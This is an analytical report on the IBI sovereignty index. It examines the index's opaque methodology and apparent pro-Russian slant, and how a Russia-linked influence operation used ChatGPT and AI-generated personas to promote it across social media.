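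Careful researchers then repeat the whole calculation with other reasonable choices to see how much the ranks depend on them. A country's rank is informative about the country if it stays between 8th and 11th place throughout, but it mostly reflects the researchers' choices if it moves between 10th and 40th.

### Seven areas, 49 indicators

The International Business Times article gives a fairly full account of the idea behind IBI's index. Because the article is favorable to IBI, it is more useful for learning what the index is supposed to do than for judging whether it succeeds.

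According to the article, the index measures the range of decisions that a state can make independently, carry out, and keep to even when they bring harm from outside. It is not meant to measure how democratic a country is or how much influence it has abroad. It covers political, economic, technological, informational, cultural, cognitive and "military-resource" sovereignty, with seven indicators for each, or 49 in total.

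The index is supposed to count dependence on other countries as a weakness only if a country could not replace what it depends on. A country that can get a critical resource from several sources, or find a substitute within a reasonable period, keeps its freedom to act. A sole supplier can put pressure on a country that has no alternative.

This idea is sensible but hard to turn into numbers. Trade statistics show where a country buys its gas, but not how quickly it could find another seller in a crisis or how long a "reasonable" period is. Somebody has to judge both, so the index probably relies most on its experts for what it is supposed to measure.

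Foreign Policy Blogs' *When Small Countries Take Technical Sovereignty into Their Own Hands*, a post by the Israel-based journalist Rachel Avraham, lists IBI's data sources as open national statistics, global data sets from bodies such as the UN and the World Bank, and structured assessments from "hundreds of specialists worldwide". IBI itself claimed more than 100 experts. Both figures could be true, but an institute with several hundred specialists would be unlikely to advertise the lower number.

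In *Behind the rhetoric of sovereignty*, an opinion piece written before the index came out, Avraham calls herself an expert of the institute, so she is not an independent observer. She writes that its teams had been working on the index "over the past year" and would present the full list of UN member states that December. She presumably meant December 2025, since other writers were quoting scores by March 2026.

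That is a lot of work for one year. With 49 indicators and nearly 200 countries, the index needs more than 9,000 numbers. A small team could download most of the statistics, but the expert assessments would take longer. Even if only three experts assessed each country and gave one score per area, each member of a panel of a hundred would have had to give about 40 scores. This is quite possible, but the experts would remember doing it.

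"Cognitive sovereignty" is the least familiar of the seven areas. Avraham's opinion piece lists political, economic, technological and institutional independence but does not mention cognitive sovereignty. International Business Times and the abstract of *The Sovereignty Gap*, the preprint that introduced the index, both name it without defining it. The abstract does include "educational capacity" among the things a state needs to stay autonomous. Education does not fit well into the other six areas, so cognitive sovereignty probably covers schools and universities.

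The term could also refer to how well a population resists foreign propaganda, and that would make a big difference to the scores. The UN publishes figures on years of schooling, but someone would have to guess how easily foreign ideas influence people in Portugal. IBI's methodology page listed the indicators, so an archived copy may show which meaning the institute intended.

### From seven scores to a total

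The post on Portugal and Argentina gives each country a total out of 700 and scores for three of the index's seven areas. IBI most likely scores each area out of 100 and adds up the results. If so, each country's scores for the other four areas must add up to its total minus the three published scores.

| Area | Portugal | Argentina | Portugal's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 71.6 | 49.8 | 21.8 |
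| Cultural | 83.1 | 86.7 | −3.6 |
| Military | 45.4 | 52.4 | −7.0 |
| The other four together | 272.3 | 239.8 | 32.5 |
| Total | 472.4 | 428.7 | 43.7 |

Foreign Policy Blogs attributes Portugal's 43.7-point lead over Argentina to strategy. According to the post, Portugal gave up control of its currency and gained stability, while Argentina kept control and went through repeated debt crises. This may be accurate economic history, but it doesn't explain much of the gap. About three quarters of the lead comes from political, technological, informational and cognitive sovereignty, and the post gives no scores for any of them.

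A plain sum also gives all seven areas the same weight, so a point for culture is worth as much as a point for defence. It lets strengths make up for weaknesses too. For example, Argentina's leads in the cultural and military areas cancel nearly half of Portugal's lead in economics. Another Foreign Policy Blogs post, *Greece vs. England* (2026), says that in IBI's model "high performance in one dimension does not neutralize weakness in another". That is true of the separate area scores but not of the total, because IBI gets it by adding them up.

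### Does joining the EU or NATO cost points?

Alliances are hard to score in any index of national independence, because a member gives up some decisions in return for protection or a say in what other members do. An index needs a rule for scoring this exchange, and the posts that use IBI's scores contain only hints of one.

They suggest that IBI does not simply take points off for EU membership. Portugal uses the euro and has to follow EU budget rules, but its economic score is far higher than Argentina's. The post on Greece does treat the euro as a loss, because Athens could not devalue its currency or set its own interest rates when the debt crisis came. Avraham's post says that following EU rules on data and cybersecurity makes institutions in Montenegro, an EU candidate, more stable but limits the decisions the country can make by itself.

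The United Kingdom would be a good test of how EU membership affects the score, because it has left the EU. A post on Foreign Policy Blogs gives the country about 77 out of 100 for political sovereignty and says that Brexit strengthened it in this area. But the post gives no score from before Brexit and does not explain how IBI arrived at 77, so readers cannot tell how much leaving the EU changed the score, if at all.

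Argentina's military score is the best clue to how the index treats NATO. The post puts Argentina ahead of Portugal, a NATO member, largely because Argentina has no significant foreign military presence on its soil. But it describes this advantage as "mostly formal", given how little Argentina spends on defence. If the seven military indicators count equally, which is a guess, each can move the area score by up to 14 points. That is twice the gap between the two countries, so the indicator for foreign troops alone could have put Argentina ahead.

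NATO members that host allied troops therefore probably lose points for doing so. This fits poorly with the idea that only irreplaceable dependencies matter, since a country might host foreign troops and still be able to defend itself without them. These countries may gain points elsewhere in the index for the protection they receive. But these posts are commentary, and some of their reasoning may not be IBI's.

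The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank separate from the American CFR, has an index based on almost the opposite view. It scores the 27 EU members on how much they contribute to European sovereignty, meaning Europe's capacity to act without other powers bullying it. A government can gain points for working through the EU. Reasonable people disagree about whether pooling power makes a small country more or less sovereign, and statistics can't settle the question. Any index has to be based on one answer, and readers need to know which.

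### How much can the experts change?

Šlerka found that the methodology page left out the experts' answers and the details of how the data were converted into scores. A reader therefore could not repeat the calculation.

In a made-up example, Country A scores 70 on the statistics and 50 from the experts, while Country B scores 60 on the statistics and 80 from the experts.

| | Statistics | Experts | Equal weights |
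|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Country B | 60 | 80 | 70 |

With equal weights, B scores 70 and A scores 60, although A leads on the statistics. Even if every figure taken from the World Bank were correct, the experts would still have decided the order.

The result also depends on the weights. If *w* is the share of the score that comes from the statistics, A gets 50 + 20*w* and B gets 80 − 20*w*. A scores higher only when *w* is greater than 0.75. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide which of the two scores higher without changing the statistics or the expert opinions.

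Without knowing the weights, readers cannot work out what score the experts gave a country. For country B, they would know the final score of 70 and could look up the statistics that produced the 60. The experts' score would be 80 if the weights were equal, a perfect 100 if the statistics made up three quarters of the final score, and about 73 if they made up one quarter.

Asking experts can still be useful, because official statistics can be out of date or dishonest, and a specialist may know that a country's parliament is powerless whatever its constitution promises. But readers need to be able to see what the experts contributed, because undisclosed scores would make it easy to slant the results. This is especially important for an index whose purpose, according to Decode39's *Russia's AI influence playbook reaches Italy* (2026), was to portray Moscow favourably and Western countries as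 increasingly dependent.

### What the preprint admits

The abstract of *The Sovereignty Gap* makes weaker claims about the index than the posts that promote it. It describes the scores as "heuristic estimates of sovereign capacity rather than cardinally measured quantities", meaning that they are informed approximations. On a cardinal scale such as weight, equal gaps represent equal differences, so the difference between 40 and 50 kilograms is the same as between 70 and 80. A ten-point gap in index scores may not always mean the same thing.

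This warning casts doubt on the totals. Adding up the scores for seven areas makes sense only if a point of cultural sovereignty is worth about as much as a point of military sovereignty, and heuristic estimates don't guarantee that. The decimals are also hard to justify, since Portugal's total of 472.4 out of 700 implies that somebody can measure its independence to within one part in 7,000.

The abstract also describes its pilot scores as "illustrative rather than externally replicated", meaning that they serve as examples and no outsider has independently obtained the same results. This is a reasonable caveat for a new method. However, nine days before the preprint appeared, Foreign Policy Blogs published a post that presented the contrast between Portugal and Argentina as "measurable", without any such warning. The pilot scores may differ from those in the public ranking, but the abstract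 does not claim that anyone has replicated the public scores either.

The preprint uses Libya in 2011, Iran, the United States and China as case studies, and applies the framework to how NATO members share the costs of defence. According to the abstract, it uses the cases to examine the reasons for measuring sovereignty in several areas at once. These four cases could show that sovereignty requires more than a strong army and a large economy, but they cannot show that nearly 200 scores are right.

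The main finding, according to the abstract, is that military and economic dominance cannot sustain a country's autonomy while education, supply-chain independence, political cohesion and informational sovereignty are declining. But if the index counts some of these factors as parts of autonomy, a country that declines in them will lose points by definition. To show that they affect autonomy, the researchers would need to compare the scores with separate evidence of it, such as whether governments later gave in to foreign pressure.

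### Indices that show their working

An index's publisher can disclose much more than IBI did. *The Global State of Democracy Indices* (Tufis and Hudson 2026) explains how International IDEA, a Stockholm-based organisation that supports democracy, calculates its scores for 174 countries. The guide covers eight steps, from finding the data to checking the results, and includes examples of the code for the steps that produce the indices.

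The indices use 155 indicators from 23 data sets. The guide names them all and gives the rules for choosing them. For example, each data set had to cover at least 130 countries and come with a credible explanation of how its makers produced the data. The guide also discloses that two of the data sets were out of date, so International IDEA's staff and consultants filled in the missing years themselves, following the originally published procedures.

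IBI must have faced similar gaps, since its index covers even more countries and many international data sets leave out the smallest ones. How it filled these gaps could greatly affect the scores of small states.

Tufis and Hudson also describe tests of whether the indicators in a group measure the same thing. IBI's military area would benefit from such a test. Argentina apparently scores well on foreign troops and badly on defence spending, and an average of the two may not describe anything. International IDEA also divides democracy less evenly, into four main attributes with six, four, four and three parts. IBI's seven areas have exactly seven indicators each, which looks more like a decision about presentation, though the data could still be good.

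An index that relies on expert opinion can still be checked. Much of International IDEA's data comes from expert surveys, but the organisation estimates the uncertainty of most of its scores and gives each country a range of possible ranks as well as a single rank. Readers can then see when the difference between two adjacent countries in the table is too small to mean anything. The post reports IBI's totals for Portugal and Argentina without any such range.

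ECFR's sovereignty index is simpler and depends heavily on judgement. For each of six subjects, such as defence or technology, its researchers choose two cases. For the economy, these are trade and investment. They score each country's capabilities and commitments separately, convert the indicators to a scale from 0 to 10, and take a weighted average. ECFR names the associate researchers who contributed and provides the scores for each case in a spreadsheet. It also states its political aim openly, which is to get EU members to build European sovereignty. Readers can check the spreadsheet for signs that this aim has influenced the scores.

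### Could an outsider reproduce a Burke score?

An outsider could not reproduce the index's scores from what Šlerka found on the methodology page. The list of indicators and sources would be enough to collect many of the statistics, but not to turn them into scores, and the experts' answers would still be missing. Reproducing International IDEA's indices requires buying one data set, which a researcher with a modest budget could do, but the answers of IBI's experts are not for sale.

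The gaps do not prove that somebody made up the scores. New institutes often document their work badly, and Šlerka's finding concerns one page, so the details may exist elsewhere. IBI could release a spreadsheet of each country's score on each indicator, together with the weights and the experts' answers, without the experts' names if they wanted privacy.

A researcher could build a version of the index without IBI's help, using only public statistics for as many of the 49 indicators as have data, and compare its ranking with IBI's. If the two rankings broadly agreed, that would suggest that the experts and the conversion rules made little difference. If some countries ranked much higher in IBI's index than in the statistical version, whatever reasonable weights the researcher used, IBI would need to explain those countries' scores.

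## How did the index and country reports favour Russia?

According to OpenAI, IBI promoted its sovereignty index "to praise Russia and denigrate Western countries". But the index ranks the United States first, China second, Switzerland third and Russia fourth, as Šlerka reported in October 2026. He remarks that the index does not look like propaganda at first sight, and few people would expect Russian propagandists to rank the United States first.

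### What fourth place is worth

Fourth out of nearly 200 countries is still a high rank. It puts Russia above all 27 EU members and every NATO country except the United States. The index thus rates Russia as more sovereign than Ukraine and three of Ukraine's main backers, Germany, France and the United Kingdom.

If Russia had come first, many readers would have dismissed the ranking. Placing it behind Switzerland, a rich and neutral democracy, makes the ranking look based on data. Putting the United States first does Russia little harm, because hardly anyone doubts that the US can act independently.

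Russia already had a favourable ranking of its own. laser.nsc.ru's *РФ заняла третье место в мире по индексу национальной силы* (2024) reports that an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences had ranked Russia third among 193 countries for "national power". The science ministry supported the project, and the Federal Protective Service, a state security agency, was one of its partners. A Western journalist would be unlikely to quote that ranking as neutral evidence. IBI ranked Russia one place lower, but its Israeli address could make its index look more independent.

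Some Russian scholars distrust such rankings. Агрба (2024), in *Индексация или инсинуация*, argues that they often disguise tools of influence that deepen inequality and divide countries. The article appeared in a journal of MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains many of Russia's diplomats. Someone who shares this view might well want a ranking that favours Russia, though nothing connects the article with IBI.

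The order of the top four countries doesn't show how far apart they are. OpenAI, Brandt and The Jerusalem Post all say the index favours Russia, but none gives Russia's rank or score. Foreign Policy Blogs published a UK score of about 77 out of 100 in March 2026, but it covers only political sovereignty. An archived copy of the full table could supply the totals for Russia, Ukraine, France, Germany and the UK. Until someone publishes them, we can't tell how far Russia finished ahead of Germany.

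### A definition that suits Moscow

According to International Business Times, the index assesses how freely a country can choose its political course and keep to it, not whether that course is "right".

By that definition, the invasion of Ukraine could count in Russia's favour, because Moscow made the decision itself, carried it out and has kept to it through years of sanctions. The definition does not cover a decision's effect on another country's sovereignty. Ukraine could lose points for relying on foreign weapons and money, even though it has fought for years to remain independent.

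The article also lists things that give a state alternatives, such as backup payment channels and domestic technology, which sanctions force a country to develop. A government that Western banks have cut off may therefore do better on such measures than one that has never needed alternatives. Avraham also treats sanctions as a test of real independence, which some states pass because they "withstand pressure and recalibrate".

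The index probably deducts points for hosting foreign troops, so alliances can also lower a country's score. None of the top four countries shares its big decisions with a stronger ally. This is consistent with the index treating alliances as dependence, but four countries are too few to show that it does, and the United States and China would score well under most rules.

None of this requires a false number. Somebody could apply the definition honestly and still produce a table that pleased the Kremlin.

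### What the country reports said

The reports were much less restrained than the ranking. Some compared two countries and others covered one. According to OpenAI, the single-country reports focused on critics of Russia's war, such as France and Germany, and on the European Union. OpenAI calls the reports typically critical and sometimes polemical, and quotes four of them.

The report on France blames "ten years of Macronism" and says the country was "opened like a safe with historical capital" and is now "sold off in parts". It presents this as the natural result of electing a man from the Rothschild bank. Emmanuel Macron did work there before he entered politics, but the Rothschild name has been common in antisemitic conspiracy theories since the nineteenth century, which makes this an odd line of attack for a supposedly Israeli institute. The passage is also impossible to check, because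 it doesn't name any companies that were sold or who bought them.

The report on Germany calls for "real military sovereignty, not dependence on American bases". It also calls for politicians who are loyal to the German people and not to "corporate boards of directors in New York". This is probably aimed at Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who used to chair the supervisory board of the German arm of BlackRock, a New York investment company. Some of the other demands, such as an industrial policy that protects jobs, are ordinary politics. The demand about American bases would matter most to Moscow, because the troops there are part of NATO's defence against Russia.

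The report on the United States uses the ranking to criticise Donald Trump. It says he arrived in Beijing "with the No. 1 sovereignty index in the world" and then took steps that amounted to "a voluntary reduction in autonomy". America's first place makes his supposed surrender look worse, even though it seems to count against any bias in the index. Citing the score also makes the argument sound like a finding, although a score from before the visit can't show what Trump gave away during it.

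The fourth example is a title, which calls Slovakia and Italy "Hostage-Countries of the 'Big' Union". Unlike hostages, both countries chose their situation. Slovakia held a referendum on joining the EU in May 2003, and 92.46% of voters were in favour, according to the Slovak Foreign Ministry's *Myths about EU* (2023). Italy helped to found the EU's predecessor. Both countries have accepted rules that limit what their governments can do. A critic may think that a bad bargain, but either country can leave the EU, as the United Kingdom did.

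Ynetnews points out that social media users could share a "study" or an index from an institute with an international name instead of an openly pro-Kremlin post. The ranking helped by making a polemic about Macron or Merz look as if it was backed by a research programme.

Some of the writing that used the index was measured rather than polemical, including Avraham's post comparing Greece with the United Kingdom. Avraham notes that 61.31% of Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms in July 2015 and that their government accepted stricter ones within days. The post also cites estimates that Brexit had left the British economy 6–8% smaller by 2025 than it would otherwise have been. Avraham concludes that both countries are still partly dependent and that absolute sovereignty is unattainable. A reader could find this gloomy about Europe, but the post does not mention Russia, and many economists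 would accept its main point about trade-offs.

### What did IBI write about Russia?

The four examples in OpenAI's report all concern Western countries or the EU. The report quotes nothing from the site about Russia, so readers see examples of the denigration but none of the praise. Brandt also writes that the index "praises Russia" but gives no example. The Jerusalem Post says the index appeared designed to praise Russia "and its allies", which is more than OpenAI claims. China's second place fits that description, but the ranks of Belarus, Iran and North Korea would be a better test.

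The missing text matters because a harsh report on France does not necessarily favour Russia, as some institutes criticise every government. If IBI had also accused Vladimir Putin of selling his country to China, the report on Macron would look like its usual style. Dozens of attacks on Western governments, alongside praise for Russia or silence about it, would be hard to explain that way. OpenAI may have found no report on Russia, or it may have found one that it did not think worth quoting.

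### The reports are stronger evidence than the ranks

Russia's fourth place is weak evidence of bias. An author who wanted to help Russia would rank it near the top, but so might an honest one who believed that nuclear weapons, natural resources and independence from allies make a country sovereign.

The country reports are harder to explain innocently than the index. Someone had to choose France as a subject and write the sentence about the safe, which no method of calculating sovereignty would produce. According to OpenAI, the single-country reports concentrated on critics of the war. That selection is stronger evidence of favouring Russia than any one insult, because the institute had nearly 200 countries to choose from.

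This evidence is also limited because OpenAI chose the examples, probably picking striking ones, and does not say how many reports it read or how many were polemical. The quoted passages show hostility to Western governments more clearly than sympathy for Moscow, and a French nationalist with no interest in Russia could have written the one about Macron.

It is reasonable to call the country reports slanted against Western governments, but the scores might be slanted or might only reflect an unusual idea of sovereignty. Either way, the index could have served Russia, because it already ranked the country fourth and people who wanted to promote Moscow's views did not need to falsify it.

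### The case for an innocent explanation

Europeans who firmly oppose Moscow often complain about their dependence on Washington. ECFR's *War and sovereignty* finds that EU members "urgently need to boost their sovereignty in security and defence". ECFR's index gave France 8.7 out of 10 in this area and Germany 6.8, but ECFR calls these scores nominal because the two governments could not agree on what they wanted. In July 2026 the French institute Ifri published a paper on how France and Germany could strengthen European sovereignty, which it lists under *European Economic Sovereignty*. A demand for "real military sovereignty" would fit in either institute's work.

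SWP's *The Tipping Point* (2025) and IBI's report differ on what sovereignty is for. *The Tipping Point*, a joint study by German and French research institutes, describes a European security order "with Ukraine and without Russia". It starts from the premise that Russia intends to gain control of Ukraine and undermine the foundations of European security. On that premise, Germany would need to be able to defend itself against Russia. The passage that OpenAI quotes from IBI's report asks for less dependence on American bases without naming any threat that Germany would then have to face alone, though a longer extract might name one.

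Russia's high rank is also defensible, and other rankings have placed it similarly. In 2023 US News & World Report ranked the United States, China and Russia as the three most powerful countries, based on a poll of 17,000 people (Business Insider, 2023). But Russia is only 14th in the Global Soft Power Index 2026, between Sweden and the Netherlands, according to bb.lv's *The Most Influential Countries in the World* (2026).

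| Ranking | What it is about | Russia's place |
|---|---|---|
| Burke Sovereignty Index, as reported in 2026 | Independence | 4th |
| Russian Academy of Sciences, 2024 | National power | 3rd |
| US News & World Report, 2023 | Perceived power | In the top three |
| Global Soft Power Index, 2026 | How positively others see a country | 14th |

Switzerland's place is no more surprising. It came first in the writer Parag Khanna's ranking of nearly 200 states. GZERO Media describes that ranking as a combination of "strength" and "stateness", or how well a state governs. Switzerland can easily rank ahead of both superpowers when a country's strength is defined differently.

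But International Business Times describes the index as a measure of independence, not influence, and the evidence on Russia's independence is mixed. Russia has nuclear weapons, a veto at the United Nations and more oil and gas than it needs. The Munich Security Conference, an annual security forum, notes that Russia has kept its economy going through sanctions evasion and clever monetary policy, diverted trade to China and persuaded North Korea to contribute at least 11,000 soldiers to the war. The Tony Blair Institute's *Russia After Ukraine* (2026) predicts a long period of "structural constraint, not collapse".

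Russia's reliance on China should lower its score under the index's rule about irreplaceable partners, because sanctions have closed many of the alternatives. Russia could still come fourth if high scores for defence and politics made up for low ones in trade and technology. If its economic and technological scores were also high, IBI would need to explain why.

An index can also favour one side without deceiving readers. StrategEast's *Westernization Index 2026* scores countries in Eastern Europe, the South Caucasus and Central Asia on how close they are to the West. It describes those that have not moved away as embedded in "systems that constrain sovereignty, freedom, and development". This is nearly the opposite of calling Slovakia a hostage of the EU. But its title includes the word "Westernization", so readers know what the index favours before they see the scores.

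### How to tell bias from an odd method

The best test would be to see whether IBI applied its rules equally to Russia, its friends and its opponents. An honest but eccentric index might treat every alliance as a loss of sovereignty. A biased one would do so mainly when the alliance was Western. The scores for individual indicators would make it possible to compare similar cases:

| Kind of dependence | Western side | Russian side |
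|---|---|---|
| Foreign troops | American bases in Germany | Russian forces in Belarus |
| Shared economic rules | Slovakia in the EU | Kazakhstan in the Eurasian Economic Union |
| One dominant partner | Europe's reliance on American weapons | Russia's reliance on trade with China |
| Outside help in the war | Western arms for Ukraine | North Korean soldiers for Russia |

No pair is a perfect match. For example, Slovakia has given up its own currency and Kazakhstan has not. One odd result would prove little, but if the Western side lost more points in all four rows, it would be difficult to argue that the method was honest.

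Earlier versions of the index would help too. If they showed that someone changed the weights shortly before publication and Russia rose from 15th to fourth, the reason for the change would matter a great deal. An instruction to the authors about where to rank Russia would settle the question. OpenAI has published no such instruction, and its records may not contain one because its models did not generate the country reports.

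## What did ChatGPT do for the operation?

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to attract readers to IBI's articles and country reports. According to OpenAI, their promotional posts appeared on five platforms, on both IBI's own accounts and accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary users.

Sharing IBI articles from profiles that seemed unconnected to the institute made the links look like recommendations rather than advertising. But anyone who opened one of these profiles could have seen that its owner shared little else. The posts also came from ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia, so the profiles probably didn't belong to real enthusiasts.

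The operators also used ChatGPT to write replies to real people on Substack, a newsletter platform where readers can comment. The replies covered a range of topics and typically asked people to follow IBI. Commenting on other people's newsletters can help an account with few followers reach those newsletters' readers. Writing a reply that fits each newsletter normally takes more work than posting a link, but a language model can draft one in seconds.

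The Substack replies weaken part of IBI's defence because they came from the IBI account. The institute argued that third parties may use its name or publications without cooperating with it, which could be true of the seemingly ordinary users. But whoever ran the IBI account was posting text from the banned ChatGPT users, though somebody outside the institute could have opened it in IBI's name.

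### The two operators and their Telegram channels

OpenAI describes the work of two operators in more detail. One wrote about IBI and also generated German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"). The posts routinely criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government, and called for better relations with Russia.

Brandt gives much the same description of the operation's posts in general. But OpenAI reports those themes only for Lahme Ente and says the IBI posts mainly promoted articles. Someone who saw only the IBI posts might therefore have seen a link to a serious paper and no opinion about Ukraine.

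Lahme Ente was the more conventional part of the campaign. As Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls, OpenAI had already disrupted a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write German political posts for Telegram and X before Germany's February 2025 federal election. Another channel with these opinions would hardly have stood out on German-language Telegram, which was crowded with similar material. The Insider's *Talking points from Moscow*, a joint investigation with Novaya Gazeta Europe, found that the network of the Russian state broadcaster RT controlled half of all social and political content there.

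The second operator also worked on IBI content and generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels, including Lahme Ente. The channels focused on Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. Some occasionally publicized IBI by posting about it or sharing its posts, but this was not the channels' only purpose.

This operator repeatedly asked ChatGPT for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian. OpenAI does not say who read them. Someone who had written all the posts would have little need for a summary, so other people may have written some of them, or the operator may have had to report to a supervisor. Either would suggest a team that divided up the work, but OpenAI has not published anything that settles this.

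One of the American channels, "American Observer", posed as a US outlet. A ChatGPT user made its profile picture. Its description offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", a phrase an American editor would be unlikely to write. "Unhackneyed" is a very rare word that a bilingual dictionary might suggest. "Hazzy" may be a misspelling of "hazy", but the phrase would still make no sense.

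ChatGPT probably didn't write that description, because it rarely makes this kind of mistake in English. The operators could have used ChatGPT to correct the sentence, but apparently didn't think to.

### What Meta found on Facebook and Instagram

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers a part of the operation that OpenAI does not describe. Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Facebook Pages and 8 Instagram accounts that it linked to people in Russia. It removed them under its policy against "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which means networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people.

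OpenAI and Meta saw different parts of the campaign. Most of the comments the operators generated with ChatGPT were in English, while Meta describes France as the network's primary focus. Meta also mentions activity on TikTok and YouTube, where OpenAI does not report finding the posts.

On Instagram, the network used AI to invent analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees. Their accounts had AI-generated profile photographs, and the same invented people appeared in Reels, Instagram's short videos, talking to the camera. Meta calls such accounts "full-stack synthetic personas" because the operators also used AI for material that supported the false identities, such as biographies, research articles and graphics.

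A fake profile with only a photograph is fairly easy to doubt. If the same face also speaks in a video, and a search for the name finds a research article, many people will stop checking. Meta says forensic analysis could still identify the AI-generated video in most of the cases it reviewed, but an ordinary Instagram user would not run one.

The invented analysts would also say whatever the operators wanted, unlike the real scholars on IBI's website. The operators could display Radim Polčák's name on the site without his knowledge, but they could not get him to record a video attacking European governments.

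According to Meta, the network used the sovereignty index to argue that certain countries were losing their independence to the United States, NATO and the EU. The country reports have a similar message, so the Instagram accounts and the website at least promoted the same view.

The operators also spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram ads, paying mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta doesn't explain why they used quetzales, an odd choice for a campaign aimed mainly at France. The sum was modest compared with the roughly $27,600 spent by another Russian network in the same report.

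### ChatGPT did not write the website

The Ynetnews report and the introduction to Brandt's article both say that ChatGPT helped create the institute or its articles. OpenAI's findings contradict this. The main text of Brandt's article instead describes AI as a tool for promoting what the operators had built.

Šlerka writes that OpenAI blocked the accounts that "helped create" the operation. This is defensible because the promotional posts were part of the operation, but readers could easily think those accounts created the institute. Paganini (2026) correctly writes in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* that ChatGPT helped create the promotion that sent people to the site.

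| Part of the operation | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Posts promoting IBI articles, and replies on Substack | ChatGPT |
| German posts for Lahme Ente | ChatGPT |
| Logos for a dozen Telegram channels, and summaries in Russian | ChatGPT |
| Articles on IBI's website | Mostly copied, in OpenAI's sample; some apparently machine-translated; none from OpenAI's models |
| Country reports | Unknown authors; not OpenAI's models |
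| Sovereignty index | Apparently IBI's own work; OpenAI does not report that ChatGPT produced it |
| Instagram personas, with their photographs and videos | AI, but Meta does not name the tool |

Meta mentions AI-generated research articles, which makes it more likely that the operators used another company's AI for some of the writing. But Meta lists these articles among the material that supported the fake personas, and does not say that they appeared on IBI's website. Neither Meta nor OpenAI says that ChatGPT made the Instagram photographs and videos.

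A reader who suspected that AI had written the site might have tried to catch the institute by running its articles through an AI-text detector. For Yunas Samad's study of Pakistan, the correct result would have been that a human wrote it, which might have reassured the reader.

Somebody could have copied the papers, listed professors without asking them and published a ranking long before ChatGPT existed, but convincing videos of invented analysts would have been much harder to make.

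### What AI added

The clearest benefit was fluent language. Brandt writes that AI let the operators promote the institute in several languages without the mistakes that had exposed earlier campaigns. That may be true of the posts, but mistakes remained elsewhere. The phrase "the Svetofor coalition" stayed on the website, and American Observer kept its baffling description.

Writing about American Observer, Paganini says that a VPN can change an IP address but "not always a sentence". ChatGPT can reword a sentence, but only if someone enters it. The operators seem to have treated ChatGPT as a tool for writing posts and overlooked text that was already online.

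AI also saves time on routine jobs. Paganini lists drafting, translation, replies, branding and keeping track of channels, and argues that a small team can keep up the pace with this help. The replies on Substack are probably the best example. Suppose someone needs 20 minutes to read a newsletter in a foreign language and write a suitable reply, but only two minutes to generate and check one with ChatGPT. In an eight-hour day, they could produce 240 replies instead of 24.

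OpenAI has not published how many posts or replies the operators generated, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much time ChatGPT saved them. The total may be only a few dozen.

Third, ChatGPT let a small group work in more languages. One operator used it to produce German posts, and its summaries would have let a Russian speaker follow channels about Poland or Türkiye without reading Polish or Turkish. A supervisor could also have used the summaries to check the work without hiring a translator for each country.

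DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it is still uncertain whether these campaigns affect public opinion. OpenAI found that typical posts in this campaign got few views, so good English was evidently not enough to attract an audience.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative propaganda* that laboratory research had supported worries about AI propaganda, but AI's usefulness in real campaigns remained hard to establish. They studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had adopted generative AI, which makes it possible to compare the site's work before and after. Nobody has published a similar comparison for IBI, and one may not be possible if its promoters used AI from the start.

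### How the posts gave the operation away

Because the operators used ChatGPT for so many jobs, they left a record of how the parts of the operation were connected. An institute in Tel Aviv and a German Telegram channel named after a lame duck had little visible connection, but OpenAI could see that the same user was writing for both. The second operator's requests for logos and summaries linked a dozen largely separate channels in the same way.

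The operators tried to hide their nationality by asking ChatGPT to remove signs of a Russian writer from the published English. This also worked against them, because they wrote the request in Russian and OpenAI could read it.

Meta says that the networks in its report were detected through their behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, and that these methods still work against operations that use AI. The IBI network is a weak example, because Meta found it only after reviewing OpenAI's information. Meta may well have then used its usual methods to identify the rest of the network.

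Brandt argues that AI companies should publish regular reports on such threats, as social media companies already do, because they can see activity that platforms and governments may miss. The IBI case supports this argument, but AI companies can see only what happens on their own services. The operators could have run a downloaded language model on their own computers. No AI company would then have had their prompts, and investigators would have had to start from the social media posts or the website.

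## Who republished, cited or read the institute's work?

Few people seem to have read the posts that promoted IBI. OpenAI reports that typical posts got few views and that the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, though it gives no figures for either. The Telegram channels had more followers, generally 10,000 to 20,000 each. But these findings cover only social media. By the time OpenAI published them, writers had already presented IBI's index in an opinion column, on a blog and on a scholarly preprint server.

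### How large was the audience on Telegram?

If OpenAI's range applies to all twelve channels whose logos one operator made with ChatGPT, the channels had between 120,000 and 240,000 followers in total. The number of people was probably smaller, because someone who follows one of these channels about Germany may well follow another. Some followers may also be fake, since channel owners can buy them.

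Even a real follower may not read much. People join a channel, mute it and forget about it. Telegram shows a view count under each post, which would be a better guide to readership, but OpenAI doesn't report those counts.

Most of the followers probably hadn't subscribed for news of the institute either. Only some of the channels posted about IBI, and only sometimes. Ynetnews, citing Der Spiegel, puts the German channel Lahme Ente at about 20,000 subscribers and gives two of its recent headlines, "What Is NATO Hiding From Us?" and "Europe's Inevitable Downfall". Someone who comes for headlines like these may scroll past a link to a paper on migration governance. The Telegram figures are therefore a better guide to the audience for pro-Russian commentary than to IBI's readership.

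It is also unclear what people who saw the posts believed, since OpenAI's report contains no evidence about this. The Jerusalem Post writes that the link to a credible-looking institution led "anyone who came across them" to believe that the accounts represented verified academic research, but that may only have been what the operators hoped.

### What does Category Three mean?

OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. Investigators seldom know what the people behind an operation wanted, which makes it hard to judge whether they succeeded. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed looking instead at something outsiders can observe, namely how far the material has spread. Brookings published the paper in 2020. It has six categories:

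| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several social media platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media, with mainstream media amplifying it |
| Five | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it |
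| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

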